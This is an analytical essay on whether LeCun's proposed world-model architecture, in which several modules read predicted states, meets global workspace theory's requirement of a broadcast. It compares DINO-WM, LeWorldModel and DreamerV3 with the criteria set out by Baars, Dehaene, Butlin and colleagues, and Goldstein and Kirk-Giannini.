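# Do World-Model States Read by Cost, Actor and Memory Modules Amount to Global Broadcast?

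## What are the world model and the global workspace?

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what will happen next. It takes the current state of the agent's surroundings and an action the agent might take, and computes the state that would follow. The idea is old in psychology, and control engineers have worked with such predictive models since the 1950s. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) put the world model at the centre of a design for a whole agent, with five other modules around it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claims originality only for the way he assembles the parts. In lecture slides the following year, LeCun (2023) called the result an architecture for "objective-driven AI". The agent's designers give it an objective, expressed as a cost, and it searches for the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost.

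The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, in 1988. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version based on brain networks. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared global workspace of small capacity broadcasts it, making it widely available to those processes.

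Several modules in LeCun's design use the states that the world model predicts. This is the one point where the two ideas meet, because a representation shared by several modules looks, at first sight, much like a broadcast. Whether it is one depends on how broadcast is defined, and LeCun does not address the question. He declines to speculate about whether his architecture could have anything like consciousness and refers the reader to Dehaene's work instead. Little published work examines directly whether this architecture has a global broadcast, so much of the argument has to be inferred from what each side has written.

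### Six modules

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the driving systems of 2022 needed millions of labelled examples and simulated trials, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). LeCun attributes this gap to the model of how things move that the teenager already has. Someone who has never driven on snow can still work out that it is slippery and that a fast turn will end in a skid. An agent with a model like that can predict what an action will do before trying it, so it needs far fewer trials on the road.

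The design divides the agent's work among six modules:

- Perception takes signals from the sensors and estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module turns a state into one number that measures how undesirable that state is.
- The actor proposes series of actions, searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and sends its first action to the motors.
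- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

Some of these names make the modules sound like more than they are. The actor is a search procedure, and the "discomfort" that LeCun has the cost module measure is a number. A predicted state is a vector, a list of numbers that represents one possible future. It need not be a picture or a sentence, and LeCun wants it to leave out some details. In Meta AI's example, a driving agent has to predict what nearby cars will do but can ignore the individual leaves on roadside trees.

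This architecture is a proposal. Meta AI lists several things LeCun had yet to define, including how to build and train the configurator and exactly how to use the memory. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part. A year later, Dawid and LeCun (2023) still described the whole as an architecture "of the future" in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. We therefore have to work out how information travels through it from a diagram and some pages of description, and we can't check a finished system where those leave a connection unspecified.

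### The robot and the cup

Suppose a domestic robot, one of the machines that Dawid and LeCun say society lacks, is carrying a full cup of coffee across a kitchen. Perception has estimated where the cup is, how far it leans and how fast the robot is moving. The actor proposes a sharp turn around the table. Before any coffee spills, the world model uses the estimated state and the proposed turn to compute the state half a second ahead, in which the cup has tipped. This prediction is a vector, and "the cup will tip" is only an English label for it.

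Three modules can use this prediction in different ways. The cost module can assign it a high cost, either because the designers built in a penalty for spills or because a trainable part of the module has learned that spills lead to costs later. The actor can use the prediction, at least through that cost, to reject the sharp turn and look for a gentler one. Short-term memory can store the predicted state with its cost, for the cost module to learn from later.

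Other parts of a robot might also benefit from the prediction. Perception could use it to follow the rim of the cup more closely. A speech module, if the designers had added one to LeCun's six modules, could use it to warn anyone standing by the table.

### The workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain also has to get results from the processes that compute them to others that could use them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report by nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, begins with the brain's specialised systems, which it calls modules in a loose sense. Each module handles a particular kind of task, and they run in parallel. This makes processing fast, but each module's results stay largely within that module. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, a psychology paper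 that sets out the theory, describes such modules as exchanging information only within "hard-wired or acquired pathways" that serve their own specialised task.

The workspace adds a shared place where information from any module can appear and influence the others. It holds far less than the modules produce, so most of what they compute never enters it. Theorists describe representations as competing for entry. A representation may win because its stimulus is strong, such as a loud bang, or because attention amplifies it when it is relevant to the current task, such as the sight of keys someone is looking for. The winning representation becomes available to other modules.

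Baars compares the global workspace to a theatre. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) retells the comparison with the specialised modules as the audience. They sit in the dark, each busy with its own work, and whatever wins a place on the small lit stage is broadcast to all of them. The audience consists of these unconscious processes, and there is no further spectator inside the head watching the show.

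In Dehaene's neural version, the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, originating in frontal and parietal areas of the brain. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, which reports an experimental test, sets out three conditions for visual information to become conscious. First, neurons in the visual areas must represent it explicitly. Second, their activity must be long and intense enough to reach a second stage of processing that involves parietal and prefrontal areas. Third, the activity must "ignite", becoming a self-sustaining state across much of the brain. Ignition is a threshold effect, so on this version the brain broadcasts a representation either fully or not at all.

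Much of the evidence comes from comparing brain activity when people consciously perceive a stimulus with activity when they do not. Robinson (2009), in *Exploring the “Global Workspace” of Consciousness*, reports that Raphael Gaillard, Lionel Naccache and colleagues found that conscious visual information spread rapidly and widely through the brain, while nonconscious visual information did not. Butlin and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained monkeys to look to one place if they had seen a very faint stimulus and to another if they had not. Activity in early visual areas depended on whether a stimulus was present, while activity in the prefrontal cortex matched the monkey's answer, even when it reported a stimulus that was not there. Results like these link conscious perception to activity well beyond the areas that first register a stimulus. They are less useful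 for the engineering question of how many processes must receive a piece of information, and by what kind of route, for it to count as broadcast.

According to the theory, routine responses can follow established paths, and the workspace is useful when a task requires something less routine. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* quotes Dehaene and colleagues, who describe the workspace's purpose as a "flexible sharing of information" that can take a stimulus through a series of non-routine steps. Butlin and colleagues give the example of planning a dinner party, which involves looking in the fridge, recalling what the guests ate last time, imagining how a dish will taste and how hard it will be to cook, and then weighing the options. These abilities aren't already linked in that order, so the workspace, on this view, maintains the goal and passes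 queries and answers among them.

### Access and experience

How much anyone may conclude about the robot depends on whether a broadcast brings experience with it. To answer that, we need the distinction the philosopher Ned Block drew in the 1990s between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. By Block's definition, as quoted by Butlin and colleagues, a state is access-conscious when a broadcast makes it available "for free use in reasoning" and for directly guiding rational action, including reporting. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or stub a toe.

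Vision science provides an example of information being used without access. An experimenter flashes a shape on a screen and covers it almost at once with a second image. People have no experience of the shape, but its properties can still affect what they do next, for instance by helping them identify something more quickly. Some process in the brain has evidently received and used information about the shape, although the person can neither report the shape nor reason from it. Butlin and colleagues use the case only to illustrate unconscious processing, but it is also relevant to the robot. Parts of a system can use information that still falls short of access, so counting the parts that use it will not show whether it is accessible.

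Global workspace theory is strongest as a theory of access. Its proponents typically present it this way, according to Butlin and colleagues, who also read it as a theory of experience because they think access and experience may coincide or even be the same property. Chandaria and colleagues describe the same disagreement. Some hold that the theory leaves open why a broadcast should feel like anything, while its defenders reply that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience in practice.

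These views are hard to test against each other because researchers usually learn what people experienced by asking them, and people can only report what they have access to. If experience were richer than access, ordinary reports would miss the surplus. In a 2006 experiment, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found two ways of masking a shape under which people identified it equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen it. Critics of the workspace theory argue that if consciousness consists in making information widely useful, this difference in consciousness should have produced a difference in performance. The result is a problem for the claim that broadcast and experience are the same thing, but much less of one for the claim that broadcast exists and gives wide access, which Lau himself accepts.

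The modest reading is therefore the safe one for the robot. If the prediction about the cup met the theory's requirements for broadcast, the robot would have access to the coming spill in the theory's sense. Whether it would experience anything would remain open. That depends on the dispute just described and on whether the right kind of computation is enough for experience, which Butlin and colleagues adopt only as a working hypothesis. In a passage he labels highly speculative, LeCun suggests that the "illusion" of consciousness may be a side effect of something like the configurator, which oversees the other modules. He does not connect consciousness with several modules sharing a predicted state.

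### Broadcast, or three deliveries?

Suppose, to simplify, that one permanent connection runs from the world model to each of the three modules that can use the prediction. (The actual wiring is more complicated, especially for the actor.) A reader of a state, as the term is used here, is any module that takes that state in. Fixed distribution means sending one state over permanent connections to a set of readers that the designer chose in advance. If the robot sends "the cup will tip" to all three modules this way, has it broadcast the prediction or only delivered it to three fixed recipients?

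One reason to call the world model's state a broadcast is that several quite different processes use it without needing a separate message for each. But if broadcast means only that one signal has several users, the robot meets the definition and so does an office temperature sensor wired to a boiler, a wall display and a device that logs the readings, which hardly anyone would call a global workspace.

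Butlin and colleagues see this difficulty in theories of consciousness generally. A theory's conditions may fit "surprisingly simple artificial systems" if read liberally, but only the human brain if read strictly. They say that a moderate reading is attractive, but that it isn't clear the evidence favours one. So preferring a certain answer for the robot is no reason to choose a particular meaning of broadcast, and each further requirement needs a reason from the theory.

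The cup example illustrates what such demands might be. One might be that the prediction must be selected over others, such as a prediction about the cat by the door, before any module receives it. Another might be that three modules reading the prediction are too few, and that it must be available to every module, including perception and the modules whose estimates and proposals went into it. A third might be that a module must gain something it could not have got any other way. For example, the speech module might become able to warn the person by the table about a spill that it had no means of foreseeing.

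## Which modules read the predicted state, and in what form?

The three permanent connections in the cup example were a simplification. Tracing what each module passes on during one planning episode in LeCun's architecture helps show which modules take in the prediction that the cup will tip. Some connections carry a whole state, while others carry an action, a single number or a set of corrections. A module that receives only these other signals can respond to the prediction without reading it.

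### One planning episode

LeCun gives the agent two ways of choosing an action. In the quick way, Mode-1, a component of the actor known as the policy module computes an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost module. In Mode-2 the agent plans, and an episode runs as follows:

1. Perception takes the sensor input, x, and an encoder, Enc, turns it into a vector that represents the current state: s = Enc(x). The cost module scores this state and stores the score.
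2. The actor proposes a series of actions. The action at time step t is a[t], and T is the number of steps the plan covers.
3. The world model, Pred, computes the state that would follow each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t], z[t]). It starts from the current state and then uses each predicted state to compute the next.
4. The cost module turns each predicted state into a number, C(s[t]). The sum of these numbers is the total cost of the plan: F = Σ C(s[t]), for t from 1 to T.
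5. The actor changes the actions so as to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 can repeat many times.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. A new episode then begins with new sensor input.
7. Short-term memory stores the states along with their costs.

The term z[t] is a latent variable that stands for whatever the current state and the action leave undetermined. If a cat is sitting by the kitchen door, one value of z[t] may give a prediction that it runs in front of the robot, and another that it stays put. LeCun omits z[t] from his first description of the episode for simplicity, and adds it when he discusses planning in an unpredictable world. He has the actor explore its values because he sees no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable. One proposed series of actions can therefore lead to many predicted states.

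LeCun writes the cost as C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix, and TC is the trainable critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms, and the configurator sets the weights. For a robot, the intrinsic terms might cover overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery. All the terms take the same state as input, so the cost module could count as one reader or many, depending on how finely one divides it. But their outputs are added together, so each term passes the rest of the agent only its contribution to the total.

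Step 5 needs a way to tell which changes would lower the cost. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how much a small change in a module's input would change its output. It can then work backwards from the total cost F, through the world model, to each action a[t]. The result is the gradient ∂F/∂a[t], the rate at which F changes as a[t] changes. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds a planner on a learned world model, and one version of the planner uses this gradient in the standard update rule, a[t] ← a[t] − η ∂F/∂a[t], where η sets the size of each correction.

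A small calculation shows how little of the prediction this passes to the actor. Suppose the state is a single number, the lean of the cup in degrees, and the cost is the square of the lean. Each unit of turning speed adds two degrees of lean, so a turn at speed 5 gives a predicted lean of 10 degrees and a cost of 100. At that point the cost rises at a rate of 20 per degree of lean, and the lean rises by 2 per unit of speed, so the gradient is 40. With η at 0.05, the actor lowers the speed from 5 to 3, and the predicted cost falls to 36.

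The actor has received the number 40 but not the predicted lean, which it can't calculate from the 40 alone. The gradient would also have been 40 if the cup had already been leaning by 15 degrees and each unit of speed had added only one degree, for a predicted lean of 20. The actor would make the same correction in both cases, although the predicted states are different.

### What travels on each connection

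The table lists the connections that LeCun describes, going by his text as well as his diagram.

| From | To | What the connection carries |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | World model, cost module, policy module | The full current state |
| Actor | World model | A proposed series of actions, with values of z[t] |
| World model | World model, at the next step | The full predicted state |
| World model | Cost module | The full predicted state |
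| World model | Policy module, when it drafts a plan or learns from one | The full predicted state |
| Cost module, back through the world model | Actor | A gradient for each action, or only a total cost |
| Cost module, back through the world model | Perception | A gradient |
| Cost module | Short-term memory | A state with its time and its cost |
| World model | Short-term memory | A query, or a new value to store |
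| Short-term memory | World model | The reply to a query |
| Short-term memory | Critic | A past state and a later cost, for training |
| Short-term memory | Policy module | Earlier states, or a stored action that suits the current state |
| All other modules | Configurator | LeCun does not specify |
| Configurator | Perception, world model, cost module, actor | Settings, such as changed parameters or extra inputs |

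The cost module and the world model itself are the only modules that certainly read full predicted states while the agent searches for a plan. The world model needs each prediction to compute the next one.

Short-term memory is a less certain case because LeCun gives two accounts of when states are stored. In his list of steps, the agent stores states and costs after each action. In his account of how the critic learns, the intrinsic cost module stores them during planning, and the stored state may be one that the world model has only predicted. He does not say whether the memory keeps predictions from plans that the actor has rejected. In the cup example, the world model predicts that the cup will tip if the agent turns sharply, and the actor rejects the sharp turn. If the memory keeps only the states from the final plan, it never stores the prediction that the cup will tip.

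The critic learns from the stored contents of the memory by adjusting itself until its output for a stored state is close to the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. Dawid and LeCun note that the world model can also use these contents to make predictions.

A module reads the memory by sending it a query. Every stored value has a key, a vector that acts as its address. The memory compares the query with all the keys, turns the comparisons into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values: Mem(q) = Σ cⱼ vⱼ, where q is the query, vⱼ is a stored value and cⱼ is its weight. Two modules that send different queries to the same memory therefore get different results, whereas two modules on the same outgoing line from the world model would get the same vector.

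LeCun also sketches a version in which the world model would output only a few changes to the state at each step. He thinks it wasteful to pass on a complete description of the world when an action has changed only a small part of it. If someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the bottle, the kitchen and the dining room have new states. So he suggests keeping the state in a memory that the world model can edit, with one entry per object or place. Each change would include the address of the entry it applies to.

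In that version, the predicted state would be the content of the memory after the edits, and the cost module would have to read the memory to score the state. LeCun does not describe that connection, but the sketch matters for the question of broadcast because a store that several modules read is a different arrangement from one vector sent to several modules.

The configurator's inputs are the largest gap in the table. Meta AI's February 2022 diagram of the architecture has a caption noting that the configurator gets inputs from other modules, but that those arrows are omitted for simplicity. LeCun's paper, published four months later, has a similar note. Its text describes the configurator as taking input from all other modules, including the world model, so predicted states may well reach it, though possibly only as a summary or as a cost. Neither document specifies the form. The answer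 would matter more for the configurator than for most modules, because it sets up the others.

### Does the actor read the prediction?

According to VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, the actor gets its input from all other modules, whereas LeCun says this of the configurator. It is roughly true of the actor too, if any kind of input counts, because the actor receives the current state from perception, stored information from the memory, settings from the configurator, and gradients from the cost module via the world model. But this doesn't tell us whether the actor receives the predicted state.

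The actor probably doesn't read the predicted state while it searches for actions. LeCun writes that it receives estimates of the cost's gradient and uses them to update the actions. Where gradients are unreliable, for example because a tiny change in an action can cause a sudden jump in cost, he suggests search methods that work without them. Many of these need only the total cost of each plan they try.

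Even if the actor reads the predicted state indirectly through the gradient, it gets only the information the cost responds to. Suppose the predicted state represents a person standing by the table, and no term of the cost depends on where people stand. Moving the person would then leave the gradient unchanged, and the actor would plan the same turn. A module that received the full prediction could have used the person's position. LeCun does not discuss this point. It is an inference from how gradients work, but it follows directly from his formulas.

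The policy module is the exception, as a part of the actor that can take in full predicted states. Besides choosing quick actions in Mode-1, it can draft a plan for the search to improve. LeCun writes this as a loop in which the world model predicts s[t+1], the policy module A computes a draft action from it, ã[t+1] = A(s[t+1]), and the world model uses that action to predict the following state.

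The policy module also reads predicted states during training. Once the search has found a good plan, the policy module can learn to produce the chosen action for each state in the plan, and all of those states except the first are predictions. This training gives the agent skills that it can later use without planning. When the agent uses them in Mode-1, the policy module reads the current state and no predictions.

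Dynamic programming, one of the search methods LeCun mentions, may be another exception. It records the lowest cost reachable from each state and reuses it whenever another plan arrives at the same state. The search has to identify states, so an actor that used it would presumably need to read them. Whether the actor reads the predicted state therefore depends on the search method and on whether a policy module takes part. In the simplest form of the cup example, which uses gradients and no policy module, the actor turns more gently without receiving any representation of a tipping cup.

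### The diagram in 2026

In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) presents a shorter version of the planner. One diagram labels perception, memory, the world model, an action sequence, a task objective and a guardrail objective. The task objective measures how well a plan achieves what the agent is supposed to do, and the guardrail objective implements safety constraints. The diagram also labels two representations that pass between the parts, one of the initial state of the world and one of the predicted sequence of states.

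The labels include no actor, critic or configurator. This diagram replaces the 2022 diagram's actor with an action sequence, which the planner searches over until the objectives are satisfied. This fits the reading that, in deliberate planning, the actor is a search procedure that works on actions and gets back costs or gradients. The same slides describe a complete, modular cognitive architecture as the long-term vision and cite the 2022 paper for it, so the omission doesn't mean that LeCun has abandoned the other modules.

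A second diagram shows a plan with two actions and labels guardrail costs twice, a task cost once, and a final state. This probably means that the guardrails apply to the prediction at every step, while the task cost applies only to the last one. A coffee-carrying robot built this way would check each predicted state for a spill, but only the final one for whether the cup had reached the table. LeCun's 2022 paper already mentions safety terms within the intrinsic cost, but the slides make it clearer that different parts of the cost can read different predictions.

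The paper and the slides also describe planning on several levels, which complicates the idea of a single shared state. In the slides' example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The upper level plans in coarse steps over a long period, and its cost is the distance to Paris. The lower level plans in finer steps, such as going down to the street, and its cost is the distance to the airport.

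In the 2022 paper's version of this scheme, the upper level passes down a condition that the lower level has to satisfy, such as being at the airport. A lower-level cost module measures how far a lower-level predicted state is from satisfying this condition. The upper level's predictions stay on the upper level, where its cost module reads them. A two-level agent thus has two series of predicted states, each with its own small set of readers, and no module is described as reading both.

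### Readers in working systems

LeCun's full architecture is a proposal, so systems that have been built are a better guide to which modules read what. DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues including LeCun, is close to the planning core of his design. Its tasks, all in simulation, are to navigate mazes, push a T-shaped block into position, and arrange rope and loose particles with a robot arm. The experimenter specifies each task with an image of the desired outcome.

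DINOv2, an image model used unchanged, divides each camera image into 196 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers, so the state contains about 75,000 numbers. The world model predicts how these numbers will change under a series of actions. The cost is the squared distance between the last predicted state, s[T], and the state that represents the goal picture, g: C = ‖s[T] − g‖².

In the main version, the planner first draws many random series of actions. The world model predicts where each one leads, and the cost formula scores each one. The planner keeps the few lowest-scoring series, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. Zhou and colleagues also tried the gradient rule, which did much worse. When the agent carried out its plan without revising it, the sampling method succeeded in 86% of the block-pushing trials and the gradient method in 28%. In a simple maze, the figures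 were 80% and 22%.

In the better version, the cost formula reduces all 75,000 numbers of the final prediction to a single cost, and the search receives that one number for each plan. Only two components of the agent read the predicted states. The world model uses each state to compute the next, and the cost uses only the last. If the arm knocked something over halfway through a plan but the final scene still matched the picture, the accident would not affect the cost. The guardrail costs in LeCun's slides would detect this kind of accident.

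DINO-WM has a third reader outside the planning loop, an optional decoder that turns predicted states back into images for people to look at. The planner works the same way with or without it. In one test, the decoder also influenced the training of the world model, and success at pushing the block fell from 92% to 80%. The decoder adds a reader without adding any ability to act, which is a reason to be careful about counting readers.

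Of the modules LeCun proposed, DINO-WM lacks the configurator, the trainable critic, the policy module and the memory that stores states with their costs. The nearest thing it has to a memory is a short window of past states, at most three in the reported tasks, which the world model uses to make its predictions. Supplying the goal picture by hand replaces part of what the configurator is supposed to do.

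Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, use the same cost and the same kind of search in *LeWorldModel*. They mainly change the state, by training the encoder and the world model together from images and reducing the whole scene to 192 numbers. The complete model has about 15 million parameters and can finish planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. During planning, still only the world model and the cost read the state, and the same proposed modules are missing.

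LeWorldModel also shows that a state can contain information that most of the agent never uses. Maes and colleagues trained small separate programs called probes to recover physical facts from the state vectors. A linear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for its angle. The researchers also compared predictions with what happened next, and the gap grew sharply when an object jumped to a random place, so a large gap could be used to detect impossible events. But the probes and the comparison were part of the researchers' tests, and the planner described in the paper has no module that reports the block's angle or reacts to an impossible event.

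Many more modules read the state in Dreamer, a series of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents learn from rewards, which work like costs with the sign reversed. *DiffDreamer* (2026) describes the third version, DreamerV3, as using a state with two parts, one deterministic and one random. Five components take this state as input: a reward predictor, a predictor of whether the episode will continue, a decoder that reconstructs the camera image, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that predicting rewards from the state lets the agent evaluate an imagined future without further contact with its environment.

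Here the actor clearly does read predicted states. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) gives the procedure for a close relative of DreamerV3. The world model imagines 15 steps ahead, and at each step the actor receives the full imagined state and chooses an action from it. The other readers then help to score the result:

R[t] = r[t] + γ c[t] ((1 − λ) V(s[t+1]) + λ R[t+1])

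R[t] is the estimated return, the reward that the agent can expect from step t onwards. r[t] is the predicted reward, c[t] is the prediction that the episode continues, and V is the critic's estimate for the next state. γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets the balance between the critic's estimate and the imagined rewards. Training makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic had estimated. The actor thus receives the prediction both as a full state when choosing an action and as a score during training.

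This wide sharing takes place during training. Maes and colleagues write that once an agent of this type has finished training, its policy acts directly and no longer needs the world model. They include Dreamer 4, a newer version from 2025. DreamerV3 still needs the recurrent part of its world model to compute the current state that the actor reads, but it doesn't have to imagine any futures before it acts. A DreamerV3 robot in the kitchen could avoid a spill without predicting it, because its actor had learned from imagined spills during training.

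DreamerV3 has an actor and a critic, as LeCun's design does, but no configurator and no search for the best plan. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds such a search, and its policy, reward and value are all functions of the same state. The long-term store in both systems is a dataset of observations, actions and rewards used for training, whereas LeCun's memory would hold states with their costs. Dreamer also has no fixed intrinsic cost, since the environment supplies the reward and a component learns to predict it. In his 2026 slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, and to use reinforcement learning only for corrections when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

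The set of readers is also easy to change. Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3's world model without rewards and connected it to a planner. It succeeded in every trial in two simple navigation tasks, but in only 30% of the block-pushing trials, compared with 90% for their own system, DINO-WM. They did the same with TD-MPC2, an agent that normally learns its states partly by predicting rewards, and it failed every trial in all four tasks for which they report success rates. They think the model struggled to learn useful states without the reward signal. If they are right, a module that reads a state can also influence what the state contains, but it does so during training, before the agent makes any particular prediction.

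## What does global workspace theory require of a broadcast?

Two components read the predicted state while DINO-WM plans, and five read it in DreamerV3. Whether either number is enough for a broadcast depends on what global workspace theory requires of one. The theory's founders usually write that workspace content goes to "many" processes or a "variety" of them, and occasionally that it goes to all. Later authors have turned the theory into lists of conditions for machines, and they disagree about how many processes the content must reach.

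AI researchers used the term "global workspace" before psychologists did. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, an overview of Baars's theory, traces the architecture to the groups led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In their work, the term meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could solve a problem together. Such cooperation presumably needs programs that write to the memory as well as programs that read it.

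### What the founders wrote

In his 1988 book, Baars offered "global broadcasting" as one of several properties of conscious events. *Global workspace dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) lists the others: a conscious content is new information to the system, is internally consistent, interacts with an implicit self-system (the unconscious framework that shapes what a person perceives), and has to fit into a small capacity. So even a perfect broadcast would give a machine only some of these properties.

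In the 2013 version of the theory, several streams of input converge on one winner, which can then set off an "any-to-many" broadcast lasting about 100 to 200 milliseconds. The broadcast can start from any region of the cortex or the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and it reaches many receivers. Only one broadcast can occur at a time because two would interfere with each other.

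Baars and his co-authors compare the broadcast to a fire alarm. An alarm has to reach many people because nobody can fully know in advance who will be needed, and each person interprets it according to local conditions. The receiving networks then signal back to the source, much as a fire department locates an alarm and starts a more specific exchange with whoever raised it.

Other descriptions of Baars's theory go further than "many". In a lecture slide, Dehaene (2026) summarises the theory as a workspace that receives the output of a single coalition of processors and broadcasts it "to all other processors". *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a paper on AI models that handle both images and text, cites Baars and Franklin (2007) for a broadcast to all processors in the system. It illustrates this with the experiment in which people counting basketball passes miss a gorilla walking through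 the game. According to the theory, the workspace never broadcast the information about the gorilla, so the viewers couldn't report it. But that explanation would also work if the broadcast reached only most processors, as long as those included the ones needed for report.

The word "other" in Dehaene's summary means that the broadcast need not reach the processors that supplied the winning content, which already have it, but must reach those whose content lost.

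Dehaene's brain-based model began with *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998). It connects a single workspace to specialised processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. The workspace neurons become active in effortful tasks that the processors can't manage alone. Their descending connections selectively mobilise some processors and suppress others. The model therefore includes a path from the workspace back to the processors, but the workspace does not have to affect all of them equally.

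Those five kinds of processor resemble LeCun's perception, actor, short-term memory, cost and configurator modules, but the two sets may not be connected in the same way. The 1998 model connects its processors through a workspace that also sends signals back to them.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, add attention as a prerequisite. Attention triggers brain-wide activity, which has to last at least roughly 100 milliseconds and makes the information available to "a variety of processes", including perceptual categorisation, long-term memorisation, evaluation and intentional action.

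They also describe an experiment that rules out the weakest definition of broadcast, which requires only that several processes use a piece of information. Participants had to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before the number appeared, the experimenters flashed another one and masked it so that nobody consciously saw it. Participants answered faster the closer the hidden number was to the visible one, so the hidden number had influenced a process that deals with quantity. When the instructions assigned larger numbers to the right hand, a hidden number above five also sped up right-hand responses, and the experimenters recorded activity in the motor cortex before participants responded. Perceptual, semantic and motor processes had all responded to a number that, according to workspace theory, was never broadcast.

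The hidden number may have passed along a single chain of processes, whereas the world model could send one prediction to several modules at once. But as with the masked shape described earlier, counting the processes that used the number can't show that it was broadcast, even when those processes are very different.

The most recent founding statement is *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020), a review by Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues. On this account, ignition gives local processors throughout the brain access to a representation. Some workspace neurons become active together while the rest are inhibited, so selection is part of the mechanism. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* quotes the neuronal theory as requiring that an object be available to "multiple brain systems", which is again a weaker requirement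 than "all".

### Four indicators

Butlin and colleagues turned these descriptions into four indicators, which they present in order of increasing strength:

- GWT-1: The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
- GWT-2: The workspace has limited capacity. This creates a bottleneck, and an attention mechanism selects what passes through it.
- GWT-3: "Global broadcast: availability of information in the workspace to all modules".
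- GWT-4: What enters the workspace depends on the current state of the system as well as on new input. The system can therefore use the workspace to query one module after another in a complex task.

GWT-3, the broadcast condition, requires every module, including the input modules, to receive the contents of the workspace. Each input module then processes information that its own earlier output may have influenced. A system can meet GWT-1 and GWT-2 but fail GWT-3 if information flows in only one direction, from several input modules into a small workspace and on to one or more output modules. Output modules, which turn the contents of the workspace into behaviour, do not need to send information back to it.

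The requirement that a broadcast reach "all" modules has weaker support than its place in the indicator suggests. When introducing the theory, Butlin and colleagues also describe conscious states as broadcast to "many" modules. They say it is an open problem how to interpret a workspace that doesn't connect every module, or a system with several workspaces. The experiments they describe compare widespread brain activity with local activity, which can't distinguish a broadcast to all modules from one to nearly all. It seems best to treat "all" as a reasonable way to make the theory precise rather than as a measured result.

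Failing GWT-3 also doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. Butlin and colleagues regard a system with more of the indicators as a better candidate for consciousness, so meeting two of the four GWT indicators still makes an architecture a better candidate than it would be if it met none.

### "Sufficiently many" modules

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, ask what the theory implies for language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act and that store their beliefs and plans as text. They think GWT-3 is too strong. On their reading of the theory, a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it meets these conditions:

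1. It contains a set of modules that process information in parallel.
2. Representations from the modules compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the activity of the modules and the current state of the workspace influence which ones win.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them coherent with each other and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to "sufficiently many" of the modules.

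Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base one of their arguments for the fourth condition on the functions of consciousness. According to Baars, consciousness helps a system pick out important information, keep its picture of the world coherent, coordinate its processes and correct its errors. They find it hard to see why any of these functions would require a broadcast to every input module.

They also use a thought experiment in which a conscious system's workspace exchanges information with all its modules, and then a module is added that can send information to the workspace but receives nothing back. It would be strange if this addition made the system unconscious, so a system could be conscious without strictly meeting GWT-3.

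I find no obvious fault in that single step, but it can be repeated.

If we keep adding modules that only send to the workspace, most of the system will eventually receive nothing from it. We can't determine from intuition, or from the phrase "sufficiently many", how many such modules a system can have before the broadcast is no longer wide enough.

The agents in a simulated town called Smallville keep everything in one long text file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini redesign them with a workspace and three modules, one for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A competition function picks 50 items for possible entry to the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other forty are the beliefs, desires and plans that score best on importance, relevance and recency. The workspace sends its results back to the belief module and the desire-and-plan module, but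 not to the perception module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that this agent would be phenomenally conscious if global workspace theory is true, so for them broadcast to two of the three modules is enough. The same agent fails GWT-3 as Butlin and colleagues word it.

Their objection to GWT-2 is less convincing. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of vastly more, not unconscious, so a workspace needn't be small. But GWT-2 only requires the workspace to hold less than the modules feeding into it can produce together. A workspace of ten thousand items could meet this requirement if the modules produced a million.

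Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also compare two other lists of requirements. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai (2021) require the workspace to copy a selected module's content immediately into "all other modules", after learning to translate between the modules' internal codes. Arthur Juliani and colleagues (2022) require only that the workspace interact with a changing set of modules. A system with three readers might satisfy the second list but not the first.

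### Six demands in one word

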